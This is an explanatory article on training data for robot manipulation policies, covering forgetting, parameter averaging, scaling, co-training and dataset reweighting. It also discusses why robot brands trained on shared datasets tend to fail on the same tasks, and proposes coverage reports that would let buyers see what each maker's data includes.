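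In the two simpler groups, the old tasks that held up under one kind of change also tended to hold up under the others, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82. Ruiz and colleagues suspect a common cause inside the policy. If so, adding recordings with new camera angles might fix only one symptom of that cause.

Training on robot data can also create a shared blind spot. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built on. OpenVLA was much worse at recognising traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather symbols, but just as good with colours. The researchers hypothesise that a policy forgets subjects that are absent from the robot data. If they are right, makers that start from different vision-language models but train on the same recordings could lose the same knowledge. Web images would then do less to make up for homes and people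 missing from the robot data than the original model's abilities suggest.

The loss may be less complete than some tests suggest. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a vision-language model's score on the POPE test fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, so guessing should score about half. A score near zero suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it may still have recognised the objects. Similarly, Ruiz and colleagues found that π0's internal features still held information about where objects were in the changed scenes, but in a form that a program trained on the original scenes couldn't read.

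*MAPS* (2025) describes methods that protect earlier knowledge by freezing part of the model during fine-tuning. Yadav and colleagues instead average the policy's parameters from before and after:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft

where θ_pre are the pretrained parameters, θ_ft are the fine-tuned ones, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. They tested this on DROID's robot setup, with demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and of putting dishes in a rack, all recorded in one place. In new settings, the averaged policies had a success rate about 40% higher than the best earlier fine-tuning methods.

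Averaging may also preserve inherited faults, because it moves fine-tuned policies back towards the pretrained policy they started from. If makers A and B start from the same pretrained policy and use the same α, the difference between their final parameters is α(θ_A − θ_B), so α = 0.5 halves the difference. Similar parameters don't always produce the same failures, as experiments on text models showed.

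### Which new data helps

The benefit of recording in varied places was clear before the large robot datasets existed. Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Learning in Homes*, built robots for less than $3,000 each and collected about 28,000 grasps in six homes. The model trained on this data succeeded in 62% of attempts with 20 new objects in three other homes, compared with 18% for a model trained on an earlier laboratory dataset.

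The laboratory data came from a different robot, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. A fairer test used the same cheap arm to collect both sets of training data and measured how well the models predicted whether a grasp would succeed. The model trained on laboratory data was right on 56% of grasps recorded in homes, and the model trained on home data was right on 73%. Both were right on about 71% of laboratory grasps, so training on home data did not reduce accuracy in the laboratory.

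More data keeps helping, but by less each time. When Shi and colleagues increased the amount of AgiBot World data used in pretraining, the average score on four real tasks rose from 0.28 with no pretraining to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations and 0.58 with 1 million. They fitted the curve

1 − score = 1.24 × n^(−0.08)

where n is the number of demonstrations. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about 17%. Earlier work by Lin and others, which Shi and colleagues cite, found a similar relationship with the number of environments and objects. These curves describe average success, so a maker could follow one for years without recording a single glass cup.

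The kind of variety in the data matters too. Varied scenes and varied skills helped Shi and colleagues' policies about equally in familiar conditions, but varied scenes helped more when the objects or surroundings changed. Variety among the people steering the robot could be harmful, because different people make the same movement at different speeds. Correcting for these speed differences raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

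A maker can add other kinds of data to its own robot's recordings and train a policy on both, which is called *co-training*. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) compares 89 policies trained on different combinations. The table summarises the effect on performance on new tasks and in changed conditions.

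| Data added to the robot's own recordings | Effect | When it was useful |
|---|---|---|
| General images and text | Helped | Both stages of training |
| Written descriptions of the robot's recordings | Helped | First stage |
| Recordings from other robots, from Open X-Embodiment | Helped | Mainly the first stage |
| Human video with written descriptions | Helped | Both stages |
| Human video converted to latent actions | Helped only when robot data was scarce | First stage |
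| The robot's own movements in compressed form | No significant benefit | — |

None of these additions significantly changed success on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. A maker that tests only its own tasks in its own laboratory would therefore see little reason to add the data.

Lin and colleagues also tested policies on a transparent cup, after fine-tuning them all on the same 200 demonstrations of putting away clean dishes. A policy pretrained only on Toyota's robot data struggled to grasp the cup, as did one with no pretraining, but a policy co-trained on all the useful kinds of data grasped it consistently. Since the fine-tuning demonstrations were the same, the broader data made the difference. Lin and colleagues attributed the failures to a lack of precision, so the extra data may have made the robot more accurate in general without teaching it anything specific about glass.

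They also found that adding images and text helped the policy keep its general visual knowledge. In *TwinBrainVLA*, however, mixing equal amounts of robot data and questions about images did not prevent the collapse in test scores, so a maker can't assume that every mixture will work.

A small amount of well-chosen data may be enough to fix a fault when the maker knows its cause. For example, demonstrations with a third object stopped π0 from relying on the camera angle.

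### Changing the mix instead of adding data

Developers can also change the weights of the sub-datasets, which Octo's developers set by rough judgement. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, calculated weights by looking for the sub-datasets on which a policy had the most room to improve. Their method solves

min over θ, max over w: Σ wᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)]

where θ are the policy's parameters, Lᵢ(θ) is its average error on sub-dataset i, Lᵢ(ref) is the error of a reference policy trained on the original mix, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If the policy's error exceeds the reference by 0.1 on one sub-dataset and 0.4 on another, the method shifts weight towards the second. Subtracting the reference error keeps the method from favouring data that no policy can learn, such as random movements.

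Hejna and colleagues applied Re-Mix to 11 parts of Open X-Embodiment and trained a new policy with the resulting dataset weights. It succeeded in 80% of attempts across six real tasks, compared with 48% for a policy using weights chosen by experts and 42% for one using the original proportions. All the policies had failed without demonstrations from the test robots, so the researchers added a few. Using Re-Mix to balance scenes within the full Bridge dataset made no notable difference.

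The method halved the share of automatically collected robot data, which may have contained poor movements. It also raised the share of a small dataset called Toto from 3.4% to 16.3%. Hejna and colleagues warn that this may have happened because Toto's movements are unusual, which isn't necessarily desirable.

They left the rest of Open X-Embodiment to later work. A year later, Toyota's researchers still used weights found by trial and error for their own selection from the collection.

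Re-Mix improves the worst case only among the sub-datasets it receives. If none of them contains a glass cup, reweighting them cannot add one. Hejna and colleagues suggest that other developers reuse their dataset weights to save computing time. That would give more developers a better data mix, but it would also give more policies the same emphasis and omissions.

### Better robots can still fail together

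Improving a shared dataset can make every robot more reliable but still make a second brand less useful as a backup. In the earlier hospital kitchen example, two brands each fail on 100 of 1,000 daily tasks. If their failures are independent, both brands fail on 10 of those tasks, which are left to the staff.

Now suppose both makers adopt a better dataset, and each robot fails on only 40 tasks. If both robots fail on the same 40, the staff have to do all of those tasks themselves, four times as many as before. A kitchen with only one brand would still benefit, because its failures would fall from 100 to 40.

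The kitchen with two brands is better off only if the second robot fails on fewer than 10 (25%) of the 40 tasks that the first one fails. This threshold depends on how much the failures overlapped originally. If the second robot had already failed on 40 of the first robot's 100 failed tasks, the staff would be no worse off even if the remaining failures overlapped completely.

Makers that use the same improved dataset could still reduce the overlap in their robots' failures by adding different data. If one records glass cups and the other records jars with wet labels, each robot could handle some objects that the other fails on. But competitors may well add the same data, since their customers complain about the same things.

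### What a buyer would need to see

Dataset developers, including NVIDIA and the DROID team, already publish some counts of what their data covers, but these counts can hide a lot of repetition. A dataset's published count would be ten scenes even if 91% of its recordings came from one of them.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, propose a measure that would reveal this, and applied it to 21 robot datasets. They take an image from the start, middle and end of each recording and turn them into a vector x. *Diversity entropy* is then

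H = −average over i of log(average over j of K(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where K is the similarity between recordings i and j. Suppose recordings of the same scene are identical, with K = 1, and recordings of different scenes have nothing in common, with K = 0. Ten equally common scenes give H = 2.3 using natural logarithms. If one scene has 91% of the recordings and the other nine have 1% each, H falls to 0.5.

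This would help a buyer compare how repetitive two datasets are, but like the earlier measures of variety, it can't identify a missing object or interaction.

A useful coverage report would list specific objects, people and interactions, and the number of separate places where each was recorded. It would need to cover both the maker's own recordings and the pretraining data. The table shows two example reports with invented figures.

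| What the recordings show | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramic cups | 4,000 recordings in 90 homes | 2,500 in 60 homes |
| Glass cups | 30 in 1 home | None |
| Jars with wet labels | None | None |
| Wheelchair user near the robot | None | 400 in 12 homes |

The buyer should test both robots on wet jars first, then on several kinds of glass in different rooms, because A's 30 recordings all come from one home. B might compensate for A's lack of wheelchair users, but only a test could confirm it. Both makers could publish these counts without releasing their recordings.

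Outside researchers can produce coverage reports for public datasets, as they have for parts of Open X-Embodiment, but only the maker can do so for private fine-tuning data. Buyers with large orders could require a coverage report before buying and ask for test results from before and after fine-tuning to see which gaps the maker had repaired.
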